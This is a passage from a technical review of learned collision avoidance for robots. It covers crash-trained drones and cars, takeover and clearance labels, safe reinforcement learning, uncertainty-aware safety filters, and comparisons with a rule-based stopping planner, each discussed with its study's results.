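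With k = 1, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than with k = 0, and it reached similar speeds. At the end of training, it completed almost 70% of its runs without a collision in both cases. The uncertainty term seems to have made some training crashes milder, but it did not make the trained car noticeably better at avoiding collisions.

A 13% difference is small when each setting has only two experiments. Suppose the car had 100 fast crashes with k = 0 and 87 with k = 1. Chance would often produce a gap that large even if the crashes were independent. They are not independent, because all the crashes in one experiment come from the same sequence of trained networks, and one network that learned badly could cause dozens of them.

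The five-second limit also favors a slow car when the measure is crashes per run. At 1.2 metres per second the car can cover 6 metres in a run, but at 0.3 it covers only 1.5 and may never reach the obstacle. Part of any reduction in crashes could therefore come from driving a shorter distance. Counting crashes per metre would account for the difference in distance.

The three tests support the claim that the method reduces the speed of collisions during training. The evidence is good in simulation, fairly good for the real drone if takeovers are an acceptable substitute for crashes, and weak for the car. Each of the three robots had very few obstacles to learn to avoid, and none of the obstacles moved.

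### Crashing on purpose

Other researchers soon trained on far more collisions, without trying to make them gentle. Gandhi and colleagues crashed a drone 11,500 times over 40 hours of flying in 20 indoor environments, or roughly once every 13 seconds. The drone took off, chose a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. Then it returned to its starting point and chose another direction. After training a first network on these flights, the researchers let it steer, so later crashes came from situations it could not yet handle.

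The software automatically labeled images from the first part of each flight as safe to continue and those from the last part before the crash as unsafe, and discarded the images in between. A network already trained to recognize everyday objects then learned to predict from one image whether the drone should keep flying straight.

To steer, the drone ran the network on the whole image, its left part and its right part. If the whole image looked safe, the drone flew on and turned slightly towards the side that looked safer. Otherwise it stopped moving forward and turned until the way ahead looked safe.

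The researchers tested the drone at six sites and compared it with human pilots and with a drone that steered by estimating depth from its camera image. Each flew five times per site. The table gives the average distance before a collision.

| Test site | Depth-based drone | Crash-trained drone | Human pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | 3.1 m | 27.9 m | 84.0 m |
| Office floor (used in training) | 14.0 m | 54.0 m | 99.9 m |
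| Entrance hall (used in training) | 13.4 m | 42.3 m | 119.6 m |
| Short corridors with right-angle turns | 11.6 m | 22.4 m | 70.6 m |
| Straight hallway | 24.9 m | 115.2 m | 95.7 m |
| Hallway with chairs | 25.5 m | 86.9 m | 69.3 m |

The crash-trained drone flew further than the depth-based one at every test site, including the four it had not trained at. It also beat the human pilots in both hallways. But the pilots could see only the drone's camera feed and had just one practice flight, so their results don't show how well an expert could do.

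A robot can learn to recognize glass by hitting it. Depth estimates tend to give the distance to whatever is behind a glass door instead of the distance to the door, but a drone that has flown into glass has recorded what it looks like just before impact. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that this is why their drone did better near the doors. However, the two drones also differed in their networks, training data and steering rules, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the crashes.

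None of this training taught the drone how severe a collision would be. The accelerometer registered how abruptly the drone stopped in each crash, but the researchers used it only to find the moment of impact. The steering rule made the drone fly forward at a single speed and stop to turn. Dividing the average distances by the average flight times gives about half a metre per second at every site, so the drone's later crashes were probably slow. This was because of the speed the researchers chose, not because of the predictor.

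### A car that trained itself

In the first study, someone had to carry the model car back to the start after each run. Several of the same researchers then built a car that needed much less help. *Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) describes a model car that detected collisions with its motion and wheel sensors, backed away and drove on. Meanwhile, a laptop kept retraining the network and sending updates to the car. A person had to step in only when the car flipped over, about every 30 minutes.

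The network took the last four camera images and a planned sequence of steering angles as input. It predicted the probability that the car would have crashed by each of the next 12 steps. In the 2017 study of cautious learning, each plan instead had a single label for the whole horizon.

In simulation, the researchers compared this design with a network that predicted how far the car would get before crashing. The car learned faster and drove better when its network predicted collisions, partly because the labels also recorded when each collision happened. This is evidence that yes-or-no collision labels can train a network well, even though they leave out near misses.

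After four hours of training on one floor of a university building, the real car drove an average of 52.4 metres before crashing on the same floor. Its median distance was 29.3 metres and its longest run was 197 metres. A car that steered at random drove 3.4 metres. A car trained on the same recordings with double Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-term value of each action, drove 7.2 metres. That comparison may understate how well Q-learning can perform, because it usually gathers its own data and can correct its errors during training.

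This car always drove at 1.2 metres per second and its planner set only the steering angle, so the planner could reduce the number of collisions but could not make them gentler. The car flipped regularly, which suggests that some collisions were hard.

### Human takeovers as a training signal

In the first study, the pilot took over the real drone to protect the hardware. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) made takeovers the main source of training data. A four-wheeled robot drove along pavements while a person walked nearby with a remote control. The person took over when the robot hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do so. They then steered it back onto the pavement and let it continue.

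The robot covered 17.4 kilometres in six hours, with 1,926 takeovers, or about one every nine metres. The network learned to predict whether a takeover would follow, given a camera image and a planned series of turns. Because most of the recordings show uneventful driving, the researchers made sure that half of the examples in each training step ended in a takeover. If a takeover came before the end of the planning horizon, they filled the remaining steps with random actions and labelled those as takeovers too, assuming that no action would have got the robot out of trouble.

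The researchers tested the robot on 2.3 kilometres of new pavement. It drove an average of 87.5 metres between takeovers, compared with 13.4 metres for a network that imitated the good parts of the same recordings and 2.0 metres for another reinforcement learning method. They could not reproduce the competing methods exactly, but small differences in implementation probably don't explain such a large gap.

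In a further test, the robot drove 1.3 kilometres of unfamiliar pavement, retrained on that drive and then repeated it. The average distance between takeovers rose from 101 to 218 metres, which corresponds to about six takeovers instead of 13. Because the robot had already seen the route, the result is stronger evidence that a robot can improve on a regular route than that it improves everywhere.

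Using takeovers instead of crashes as labels lets the robot learn that the street is dangerous without being hit by a car, since a person can recognise the danger before it does any harm. But the label is the same whether the robot was about to roll into an empty driveway or into a child, so the network cannot learn which mistake is worse. The planner in LaND chose only a direction and minimised the predicted chance of a takeover.

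The signal also depends on somebody watching the robot all the time. Kahn and colleagues call this tedious and costly, and suggest that a robot could instead ask for attention when it is uncertain.

### Reproducing real collisions

Some researchers still train on real collisions. In 2026, Han and colleagues developed an indoor robot that learned from about 10,000 samples of collision-free driving and about 10,000 from collisions that an earlier version had caused. For each collision, the researchers used their map of the building to compute a path that would have avoided it. They then used these corrected paths to train the network that chooses the robot's path.

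A separate network estimates the probability of a collision from a single depth image. It does not take the planned actions as input, so the robot cannot use it to compare one path with another. When the probability is high, the software adjusts the robot's estimates of where its next intermediate goals are. Errors in these estimates build up over a long route and can lead the robot into a wall.

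The researchers scored each run between 0 and 1. A run earned points only if the robot reached the goal in time without a collision, and detours lowered the score. The robot averaged 0.80 over two runs on each of nine routes, all in buildings where it had not trained. The best of three published navigation models averaged 0.60.

A smaller test on two other routes shows more directly what the collision data contributed. A version of the robot trained only on collision-free driving scored 0.25. Adding the collision data raised this to 0.49, and adding the goal correction raised it to 0.73. Collision data appears to help, but the second version also had twice as much data as the first, which could explain some of the gain. The second version also covered slightly less of the routes on average than the first, 73% against 82%.

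### Clearance labels instead of crashes

Robots can also learn to avoid collisions without colliding. The network in MonoMPC (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) learns to predict clearance, and a robot using the system did better in real-world tests than two established navigation systems. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved version.

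To collect training data, a person or an automatic planner drove a robot around obstacles while a lidar (a laser scanner) measured the distances to them. This produced 278,518 recorded scenes. For each scene, software generated 50 paths in addition to the one the robot was meant to follow, and used the lidar measurements to calculate how close each path would have come to an obstacle. The network therefore trained on about 14 million labeled paths, including unsafe ones that the robot never had to try.

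After training, the robot navigates with one ordinary camera. A ready-made network estimates depth in the current image and in 20 earlier ones from the last two seconds. The clearance predictor uses these estimates and a planned series of movements to compute a mean and a variance for the smallest clearance over the next five seconds.

The earlier images matter because the camera covers only 69 degrees of the robot's surroundings. In one case the researchers show, a planned path would have brought the robot's centre within 12 centimetres of an obstacle that had just left the camera's view. MonoMPC, which uses only the latest image, classified the path as safe. The new predictor, which also had earlier images showing the obstacle, classified the path as unsafe.

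The planner normally requires the robot's centre to stay at least 35 centimetres from any obstacle. On its own, this limit would let a fast robot arrive just outside it with no room left to brake. The researchers therefore also restrict how much of the current clearance a plan may use up:

smallest allowed clearance = 0.35 + (1 − γ) × (current clearance − 0.35)

With γ = 1 this is the original limit, and a smaller γ makes the robot react to obstacles from further away. The researchers used γ = 0.95, so a plan has to keep a clearance of 0.45 metres if the nearest obstacle is 2.35 metres away. The planner adds a penalty when the risk of breaking this rule is too high and weighs that penalty against progress towards the goal. A second network, trained on demonstrations, provides the weights, whereas Kahn and colleagues had to choose λ by hand.

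### Results for the 2026 system

The researchers compared the new system with MonoMPC on three courses made of cardboard boxes, using the same kind of wheeled robot and 30 runs per method on each course.

| Course | 2026 system: runs with a collision | Average speed | MonoMPC: runs with a collision | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 7% | 0.77 m/s | 37% | 0.28 m/s |
| Easier grid of boxes | 3% | 0.81 m/s | 23% | 0.36 m/s |
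| Harder grid of boxes | 0% | 0.76 m/s | 70% | 0.31 m/s |

In the corridor, the new system collided in 4% of its runs at an average of 0.80 metres per second. FlowNav, a network that turns camera images directly into a path without checking the path for collisions, collided in 50% of its runs at an average of 0.27 metres per second.

The 4% is odd, because one collision in 30 runs would be 3% and two would be 7%. In the comparison with MonoMPC, the same system has a collision rate of 7% in the corridor. The discrepancy hardly matters next to FlowNav's 50%, but it matters for judging how safe the new system is. Thirty runs are too few to establish that. Even on the harder grid, where the system had no collisions, the true collision rate could be nearly 10%.

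The improvement over MonoMPC is too large to be due to chance. It came from several changes, including the image history, the new training procedure and the learned weights, and the collision rates don't show how much each contributed. The developers ran all the tests themselves, and the boxes did not move. A demonstration on a drone without retraining suggests that the system can work on other machines, but the researchers give no collision rate for the drone.

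Training on clearance removes much of the learning dilemma, since the robot gets examples of bad plans without carrying them out. However, the labels are only as accurate as the lidar. A laser scanner can miss clean glass, and the software would then label a path through a glass door as safe. A robot that learns by colliding would get the correct label when it bumped into the door. The tests with cardboard boxes would not reveal this kind of error.

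The new system also drops the ensemble that Kahn and colleagues used to detect unfamiliar situations. Its single predictor returns a variance, which may stay low in an unfamiliar place even when the prediction is wrong. In their earlier paper on MonoMPC, Sharma and colleagues noted that ensembles take a lot of computation and listed less demanding ways of measuring this kind of uncertainty as future work.

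### Missing impact speeds

The 2026 system had fewer collisions than MonoMPC while driving more than twice as fast. Its collisions may not have done less harm in total, because harm also depends on how fast the robot was moving when it hit the boxes. Sharma and colleagues report only travel speeds, and Han and colleagues give no impact speeds for their robot either.

The robots have the same mass, so their average impact energy per run in the corridor can be roughly compared by multiplying the share of runs with a collision by the square of the impact speed. If both systems hit the boxes at their average travel speeds, the result is 0.042 for the 2026 system and 0.029 for MonoMPC. The 2026 system would then have less than a fifth as many collisions but about 40% more impact energy.

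If both systems hit the boxes at their peak speeds, which averaged 1.00 and 0.86 metres per second, the figures are 0.07 and 0.27, and the new system does far better. The real impact speeds could lie anywhere in this range or below it, because a robot may brake before it hits something. The trial logs record the robot's speed at every step, so the researchers could probably use them to work out the speed at each collision.

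## Simulation studies of safe exploration and learned safety constraints

In a simulator, researchers can let a robot crash thousands of times without breaking it. They can count the crashes exactly, log the speed of every impact, and restart the robot from the same position with one part of its software changed. They need many runs because good robots rarely collide. Telling a 1% collision rate from a 2% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 2,300 runs of each method. Sharma and colleagues ran each method 30 times on each of their courses.

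Simulation also lets researchers check a learned safety model against a correct answer. For a simple simulated car whose motion follows a known formula, a computer can calculate the inevitable collision states on a grid. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) did this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* for a car that drives at 1 metre per second and can only steer. They then compared a learned safety model with the calculated states at every position and heading on the grid, which nobody could do with a real car.

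### A limit on expected cost

Most of these studies use reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, for example for reaching a goal. It learns a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into an action. To include safety, researchers add a cost for unsafe events and look for the policy that solves this problem:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total safety cost ≤ d

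The engineer chooses d, the limit on expected cost. A large task reward can outweigh the speed-weighted penalty, but a policy whose expected cost exceeds d violates the limit however high its reward.

Each collision usually has a cost of 1. If a run ends at the first collision, the expected cost is the probability of a collision, so d = 0.03 allows an average of three collisions per hundred runs. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) chose a yes-or-no cost in *Recovery RL* because it is easier to provide than a graded one, but it counts a scrape the same as a full-speed impact. The table uses invented numbers to compare two policies.

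| | Runs with a collision | Impact speed | Expected cost at 1 per collision | Expected cost at speed squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow policy | 4% | 0.1 m/s | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Fast policy | 3% | 2 m/s | 0.03 | 0.12 |

With d = 0.03, the slow policy exceeds the limit and the fast policy stays within it, although the fast policy's expected cost is 300 times higher when cost is defined as speed squared.

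An engineer could use speed squared as the cost, so that the limit covers both frequency and severity, as the speed-weighted penalty does. The limit would still apply only to an average, however. One crash at 10 metres per second in a thousand runs has the same expected cost as one bump at 1 metre per second in ten runs, but few people would consider them equally acceptable.

A planner can also apply a limit to each step of a path instead of to the average over many runs. In *Safe and Efficient Path Planning under Uncertainty via Deep Collision Probability Fields*, Herrmann, Zach and colleagues (2024) trained networks to estimate the probability that a robot overlaps an obstacle whose position it knows only roughly. For each training example, a computer drew up to four million possible obstacle positions and counted the overlaps. This gave the networks accurate probabilities to learn from,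 whereas a real robot finds out only whether it collided on each run. For extra caution, the planner can use the upper end of the 95% confidence interval from an ensemble of networks. It rejects any path on which the probability exceeds the limit at any step, regardless of the robot's speed at that step.

### Estimating future risk

To stay within a limit on collisions, the robot needs an estimate of an action's risk before taking it. A safety critic is a model that estimates the risk of a later collision from the robot's current state and one action. It assumes that the robot will follow its current policy after that action, so unlike a collision predictor, it does not need a planned sequence of actions. The estimates go out of date when the policy changes, so the software keeps retraining the critic.

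In training, the critic learns to match a target risk. The target is 1 if the robot is in a collision, and otherwise γ times the estimated risk at the next step, where γ is between 0 and 1. Over many updates, the high value at the collision spreads back to the states and actions that led there. A collision that is certain to happen in k steps gets a risk of γ to the power k.

This discounting determines how early the robot gets a warning. Suppose γ is 0.9, the robot acts ten times per second, and the software intervenes when the risk exceeds 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen has a risk of 0.28 at 12 steps away and 0.31 at 11, so the warning comes 1.1 seconds before impact. If the robot needs two seconds to stop, the risk is only 0.12 when it has to start braking.

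The software can use these estimates to block a risky action and draw another one from the policy. It can also hand control to a recovery policy, a second policy trained only to reduce the risk. Or it can subtract a penalty for risk from the reward during training, so that the main policy learns to avoid risky actions. Blocking helps only if a safer action is available, and recovery helps only if the second policy can get the robot out of trouble. A penalty needs neither, but it doesn't stop the robot from taking risky actions until the policy has learned from it.

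### Switching to a recovery policy

Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the safety critic and the recovery policy on examples of collisions before the robot attempted its task. For the navigation tasks, they collected these examples by placing the robot in different parts of the environment and steering it towards the nearest obstacle. Once the robot began its task, the task policy proposed an action at every step, and the recovery policy took over whenever the critic's estimate of the collision risk for that action was above a threshold.

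The task policy can easily learn the wrong lesson from this arrangement. If it proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy turns the robot away, the recording contains only the turn. The researchers therefore stored the proposed action with the actual result. Without this step, the robot rarely completed its task.

Recovery RL was tested in six simulated environments. In four of them, the robot had to navigate past obstacles or through a maze, in one case using only camera images. In the other two, a robot arm had to pick out one block without toppling any. The measure of performance was the number of successes during training divided by the number of safety violations. This ratio was 2 to 20 times higher for Recovery RL than for the next best of five methods that train a single policy for both the task and safety. Much of the improvement was in safety, because the other methods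 often completed the task about as many times but had many more violations. On a real surgical robot arm that had to avoid small printed obstacles, the ratio was three times higher, based on three training runs per method.

The ratio covers only training on the task, so it leaves out the collisions that the researchers caused on purpose beforehand. The method did much worse without those examples. In the block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough, but performance fell sharply with fewer.

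In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy either was not good enough to avoid the collision or took over after it had become inevitable. In an inevitable collision state, the robot should make the impact gentle, but a cost of 1 per collision does little to encourage this. Because later costs are discounted, the recovery policy gains something by delaying the impact. Braking delays the impact and also softens it, but a detour at full speed can delay it just as well.

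Later systems also depend on the quality of their recovery policies. *SEVI* (2026) trains its recovery policy on recordings of people steering the robot back from the edge of failure, 150 for each simulated task and 200 for a real robot inserting a USB plug. *SafeExplorer* addresses the case where the recovery policy often fails, but it still needs one trained in advance.

### Overestimating the risk on purpose

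A critic trained on few collisions may underestimate the risk of an action the robot has never tried. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to overestimate that risk instead. An extra training term raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recordings. The two effects largely cancel out for actions common to both, but the estimate stays high for actions that the policy favours and the robot has hardly tried. Kahn and colleagues used disagreement in an ensemble for the same purpose, whereas this method needs only one critic.

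Bharadhwaj and colleagues used the critic both to choose actions and to train the policy. At each step, the software draws 100 candidate actions from the policy and carries out the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none of them meets the safety threshold. In training, the policy maximises

reward − w × (estimated risk − d)

The software raises the penalty weight w while the estimated risk is above the limit and lowers it otherwise, so the engineer does not have to guess the right value.

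In five simulated environments, the method had up to 50% fewer failures during training than earlier methods for safe exploration, with similar or better task performance. Two of the environments were navigation tasks in which the robot failed if it spent too long in traps, two involved pushing a block with an arm, and one involved a four-legged robot learning to walk. The researchers repeated each experiment four times. One of the earlier methods, which used an ensemble as its safety critic, also reached almost no failures in the end but took longer.

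Even with the limit set to zero, there were quite a few failures early in training because the critic was inaccurate at first. A robot that learns only from its own experience must fail a few times before it can recognise a failure. The researchers prove that, if the limit shrinks at a suitable rate, the total number of failures grows at most with the square root of the amount of experience, so four times as much experience brings at most about twice as many failures. But they could not precisely account in the proof for the critic's early errors, which caused many of the observed failures.

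### Unfamiliar pedestrians

Lütjens and colleagues studied the effects of changing conditions after training. They trained a simulated robot to avoid one moving pedestrian, which followed a standard rule under which each party does part of the avoiding. The robot received the pedestrian's position, speed and size as numbers. After training, the researchers altered these numbers and measured how uncertain the robot's networks were about collisions, summed over its 11 possible headings.

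| Condition | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.36 |
| Noise added | 0.82 |
| Speed hidden | 1.37 |
| One in five observations missing | 1.93 |
| Position hidden | 2.41 |

The uncertainty rose in all four altered conditions. In three of them, the robot had fewer collisions than one without the uncertainty penalty. In the fourth, where observations were missing, the two robots collided about equally often.

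These changes all affected the sensor data. When the researchers tested the robot with pedestrians who did not cooperate, however, the uncertainty did not rise significantly. This may be because these pedestrians resembled those in the training data, since a cooperative pedestrian who is still far away also walks straight ahead. It may also be because dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty. The robot therefore got no warning about the kind of pedestrian that Lütjens and colleagues had used as their main example of a dangerous surprise.

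Their training method also depends on crashes being harmless. The planner gave uncertain actions a bonus early in training, then gradually changed the bonus into a penalty. With a constant penalty, a robot that started close to an obstacle never learned to get around it, and 80% of its runs ended in a collision. The bonus solved this problem by making the robot explore. But a robot that favors uncertain actions will probably crash more at first, which is much less acceptable in a hospital corridor than in a simulator.

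### A filter that treats the unfamiliar as a failure

A safety filter changes another controller's commands only as much as needed to satisfy a safety condition, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026). Several recent filters rely on a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how these numbers will change after an action. The software can use these predictions to test actions before the robot carries them out.

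Seo and colleagues built such a filter, called UNISafe. They trained the world model on a fixed set of recordings, some of which ended in failures, and trained a classifier to recognise the failures. Another network learned a safety value, which measures how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible. A value below zero means that the world model predicts failure whatever the robot does, so the robot is in a learned version of an inevitable collision state. A fallback policy learned to choose the actions with the highest safety value.

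While the robot is working, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If the safety value of that result is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

World models can make strange predictions about situations they have not been trained on. In one example, a model was trained on recordings in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden area. In the model's predictions, a car driving towards that area suddenly jumped to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

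To catch such cases, an ensemble of networks also predicts the result of each action. The software measures how much their predictions differ, after subtracting the random variation that each network predicts. It sets a threshold for this difference using recordings kept out of training, so that familiar movements rarely exceed it. Any movement above the threshold counts as a failure, like a collision. Because the fallback policy trains with this rule, it learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations before the robot reaches them.

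The threshold has to be about right. In a test with the simulated car, Seo and colleagues used only recordings of safe driving, so that every failure was unfamiliar. The filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states, but only 43% when the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3.

Another test of UNISafe used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 random starting positions.

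| | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Treating unfamiliar movements as failures prevented a third of the failures that remained with the simpler filter, but made the filter intervene about five times as often. A variant that did not subtract the random variation had slightly fewer failures (18%) but left 28% of the runs unfinished. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 failed attempts by a real robot arm to take a block from a tower, and the tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the simpler filter. Because this test involved falling blocks, it supports the method in general more than its use in navigation.

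Work on mobile robots has begun to measure how much such safety filters restrict robots unnecessarily. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared three designs in a camera-based navigation task. The design that used a separate network trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

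UNISafe assumes that the networks in its ensemble will disagree when the world model is wrong. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it uses disagreement to identify where a learned model is accurate enough to train a filter. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found a simple case in which this assumption fails. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks made similar wrong predictions, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The higher speed gave the car 2.25 times the kinetic energy, so the collision that the filter missed was more severe than any at normal speed.

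Cao and Bansal instead compare the world model's prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. If the difference is large, their filter considers a range of possible states around the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value among them. In the slippery zone, the difference rose sharply as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car away in time.

In the researchers' simulated arm task, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters when they changed the timing of the model or delayed its camera images, but it classified so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. On a real arm with delayed images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best earlier filter.

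The new filter can react only after a prediction has turned out wrong. That is early enough if the error shows up some distance from the obstacle, as it did in the slippery zone. But a robot driving towards a clean glass door might see exactly what its model predicted until it hits the glass.

### Weighting mistakes by severity

All of these methods treat failure as a yes-or-no outcome. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, weighted the predictor's training examples by severity. In 2,000 simulated runs, a robot drove across a square arena with eight obstacles, and the predictor used one second of sensor data to predict whether a failure would occur in the next five seconds. Straying more than 3 metres from the direct route had a cost of 1, coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle had a cost of 5, and a collision had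 a cost of 25. Each training example got a weight of 1 plus twice its cost, so a near miss counted 11 times as much as normal driving and a collision 51 times as much.

High-severity recall is the share of dangerous situations (near misses and collisions) for which the predictor raises an alarm. The table shows the results for logistic regression, the simplest of the four kinds of predictor in the study.

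| Training method | High-severity recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No severity weights | 0.851 | 14% |
| No severity weights, lower alarm threshold | 0.918 | 24% |
| Fixed severity weights | 0.985 | 33% |
| Weights that also depend on speed, distance and sensor quality | 0.998 | 50% |

The fixed weights raised recall from 0.851 to 0.985 but more than doubled the false-alarm rate. Because any predictor can catch more dangerous situations by raising more alarms, Ferzana compared the two weighted versions with both set to a false-alarm rate of about 33%. Recall was then 0.984 with the fixed weights and 0.986 with the adaptive ones, so almost all of the adaptive weights' advantage had come from extra alarms.

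Ferzana did not make the same comparison between the unweighted predictor and the one with fixed weights, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 0.851 to 0.985 would remain. Other results suggest that much of the rise also came from caution. Lowering the alarm threshold without severity weights produced half of the gain with half of the extra false alarms. The weights also slightly reduced the probability that the predictor scored a random failure above a random example of normal driving, from 0.943 to 0.934.

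Using a better model helped more than adding severity weights. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, reached a recall of 0.998 without severity weights, and 98% of its alarms were correct, compared with 69% for logistic regression with fixed weights.

The 2,000 runs contained no collisions, so these recall figures cover only near misses. Ferzana therefore added 600 runs in which the robot avoided obstacles less reliably, and 108 of them ended in a collision. Without severity weights, the predictor recognised 85.0% of the examples that preceded a collision, with a false-alarm rate of 24%. Fixed weights raised these figures to 96.6% and 41%, and adaptive weights raised them to 98.4% and 80%. A predictor that raised alarms at random 80% of the time would recognise 80% of these examples. Ferzana considers the fixed weights more practical for most robots.

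The weights also represent severity only roughly. The fixed weights treat all collisions alike, as the 0-or-1 cost does. The adaptive weights include speed, but when a robot with reliable sensors is next to an obstacle, the cost of a collision is only about 20% higher at top speed than at a standstill. Because the predictor never controlled the robot, the study cannot show whether the predictor's alarms would have made collisions less likely or less severe.

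### Contact, sensor faults and people

Ferzana's simulator records a collision when the robot comes within 0.2 metres of an obstacle, and does not calculate what happens when they touch. In Recovery RL, a run ends at the first violation. A simulation of this kind can give the speed of an impact, but not whether the robot would bounce off, tip over or trap somebody's foot. More detailed simulators calculate contact forces, which is necessary when a block can topple, but the results depend on the friction and stiffness an engineer enters for each material.

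Simulated sensor faults are also limited to those somebody thought of. Lütjens and colleagues added random noise and removed observations, Ferzana made range sensors drop out, and Cao and Bansal delayed the camera images. Random noise tends to average out over several readings, but a dirty lens or a low sun can make every reading wrong in the same direction for minutes. Lütjens and colleagues write that nobody can design a simulation that captures every new situation a robot might meet.

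People are harder still to simulate, because they react to the robot. The filter in *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) assumes that other objects will move the same way whatever the robot does. This is reasonable for a rolling ball, but a pedestrian may step aside when a robot approaches or walk in front of it when it slows down. A robot trained among simulated pedestrians who always help avoid collisions can learn to drive in a way that is safe only if real people do the same. Replaying recordings of real pedestrians would not solve this problem, because the recorded pedestrians do not react to the simulated robot.

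## Learned predictors compared with hand-written rules

A learned collision predictor is worth using only if it outperforms a simpler method, such as the rule that a robot must always be able to stop within space it has seen to be free. To test this, researchers have to run a robot with each method over the same course and compare speed as well as collisions.

### A stopping rule against five measurements

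Richter, Ware and Roy (2014), in *High-Speed Autonomous Navigation of Unknown Environments using Learned Probabilities of Collision*, made the cleanest comparison of this kind. They simulated a small car with a laser scanner that had to reach a goal as fast as possible in a place it had never seen, building a map as it drove. They gave this car three planners in turn:

- The greedy planner treated everything outside the map as free and drove towards the goal at full speed.
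- The rule-based planner treated everything outside the map as blocked. It kept the car's stopping distance shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle and to the edge of the map.
- The learned planner could drive beyond the edge of the map, but it weighed the probability of a collision against the time it would save.

The learned planner's collision predictor used only five measurements: the distance to the nearest obstacle, the distance to the edge of the map, the car's speed towards each of these, and its overall speed. Logistic regression multiplied each measurement by a weight, added the results and converted the sum into a probability. To collect training data, the researchers let the greedy planner drive 250 runs on one map and recorded which ended in a crash. The runs took about 15 minutes to simulate, and fitting the weights took 0.03 seconds.

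The predictor gives the probability p that the car will enter an inevitable collision state before it next replans. For a longer plan, the planner combines the probabilities of the individual steps:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A plan with a 2% risk at each of ten steps has a total risk of about 18%. The planner then minimises

P × collision penalty + (1 − P) × duration of the plan + estimated cost of the remaining route

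The researchers ran each planner 50 times on the training map and 50 times on each of three new maps. The table gives the average time to the goal and the share of successful runs.

| Map | Greedy | Stopping rule | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training map | 7.1 s, 20% | 14.9 s, 100% | 9.1 s, 100% |
| Test map 1 | 6.5 s, 32% | 18.6 s, 96% | 13.7 s, 94% |
| Test map 2 | 3.3 s, 46% | 8.4 s, 100% | 6.8 s, 100% |
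| Test map 3 | 6.1 s, 12% | 10.0 s, 92% | 7.9 s, 100% |

The learned planner took 39% less time on the map it had trained on and 19% to 26% less on the new ones. The two careful planners succeeded about equally often. They differed by a single run on the first test map, and over all four maps the learned planner failed 3 times in 200 runs and the rule-based one 6 times.

The rule-based planner failed in some tight spots because the researchers made every planner keep moving forward, and the car could not turn sharply enough to avoid a collision. If it had been free to stop in free space, it should have had no collisions, although it might have got stuck. The success rates therefore understate how well the rule prevents collisions.

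The comparison also overstates how much the stopping rule has to slow the robot. The rule-based planner took the inside of every curve, which is the shortest route but keeps the next stretch of corridor hidden longest. The learned planner swung wide around blind corners, which let the robot see more of the corridor and drive faster, even though its routes were up to a third longer. A planner that obeys the stopping rule could also swing wide. In his 2017 thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, Richter trained a model to predict which movements would reveal more of the map, and the robot drove faster even under conventional safety constraints.

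How much the learned planner helps also depends on the car's speed limit. At a limit of 1 metre per second, the rule-based planner arrived first because both cars drove at the limit and its route was shorter. The learned planner's advantage grew with the speed limit up to about 4 metres per second and then levelled off.

An engineer can read the learned planner's five weights and check that they make sense, for example that speed near the edge of the map raises the risk. But sensible weights don't guarantee that the car can stop. The weights also apply to only one vehicle. When Richter and colleagues changed how sharply the simulated car could brake and turn, training produced clearly different weights. With the stopping rule, the engineer only has to enter the new braking figure.

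### The stopping rule as a starting assumption

The five weights give a probability even in a forest that looks nothing like the training map, where it may be unreliable. In 2015, Richter and colleagues addressed this problem by building the stopping rule into the predictor as a prior, an assumption that determines the prediction when there are no relevant data and matters less as data accumulate.

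This predictor was trained on about 50,000 simulated examples. For each one, the simulator placed the car at a random point on a map, chose a random movement, and searched for a way to continue for another 6 metres without hitting anything. If it found none, it labelled the movement 1, and otherwise 0. Since the simulator has the whole map, it can label inevitable collision states this way without driving the car into a wall.

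To assess a new movement, the predictor looks for similar examples. It compares them on four features: the clearance along the path, the average free distance in a 60-degree cone ahead, the length of the straight free path ahead, and the speed at the end of the movement. Each example counts for more the closer it is to the new movement. The probability of a collision is then

P = (α + weighted number of similar examples labelled 1) / (α + β + weighted number of all similar examples)

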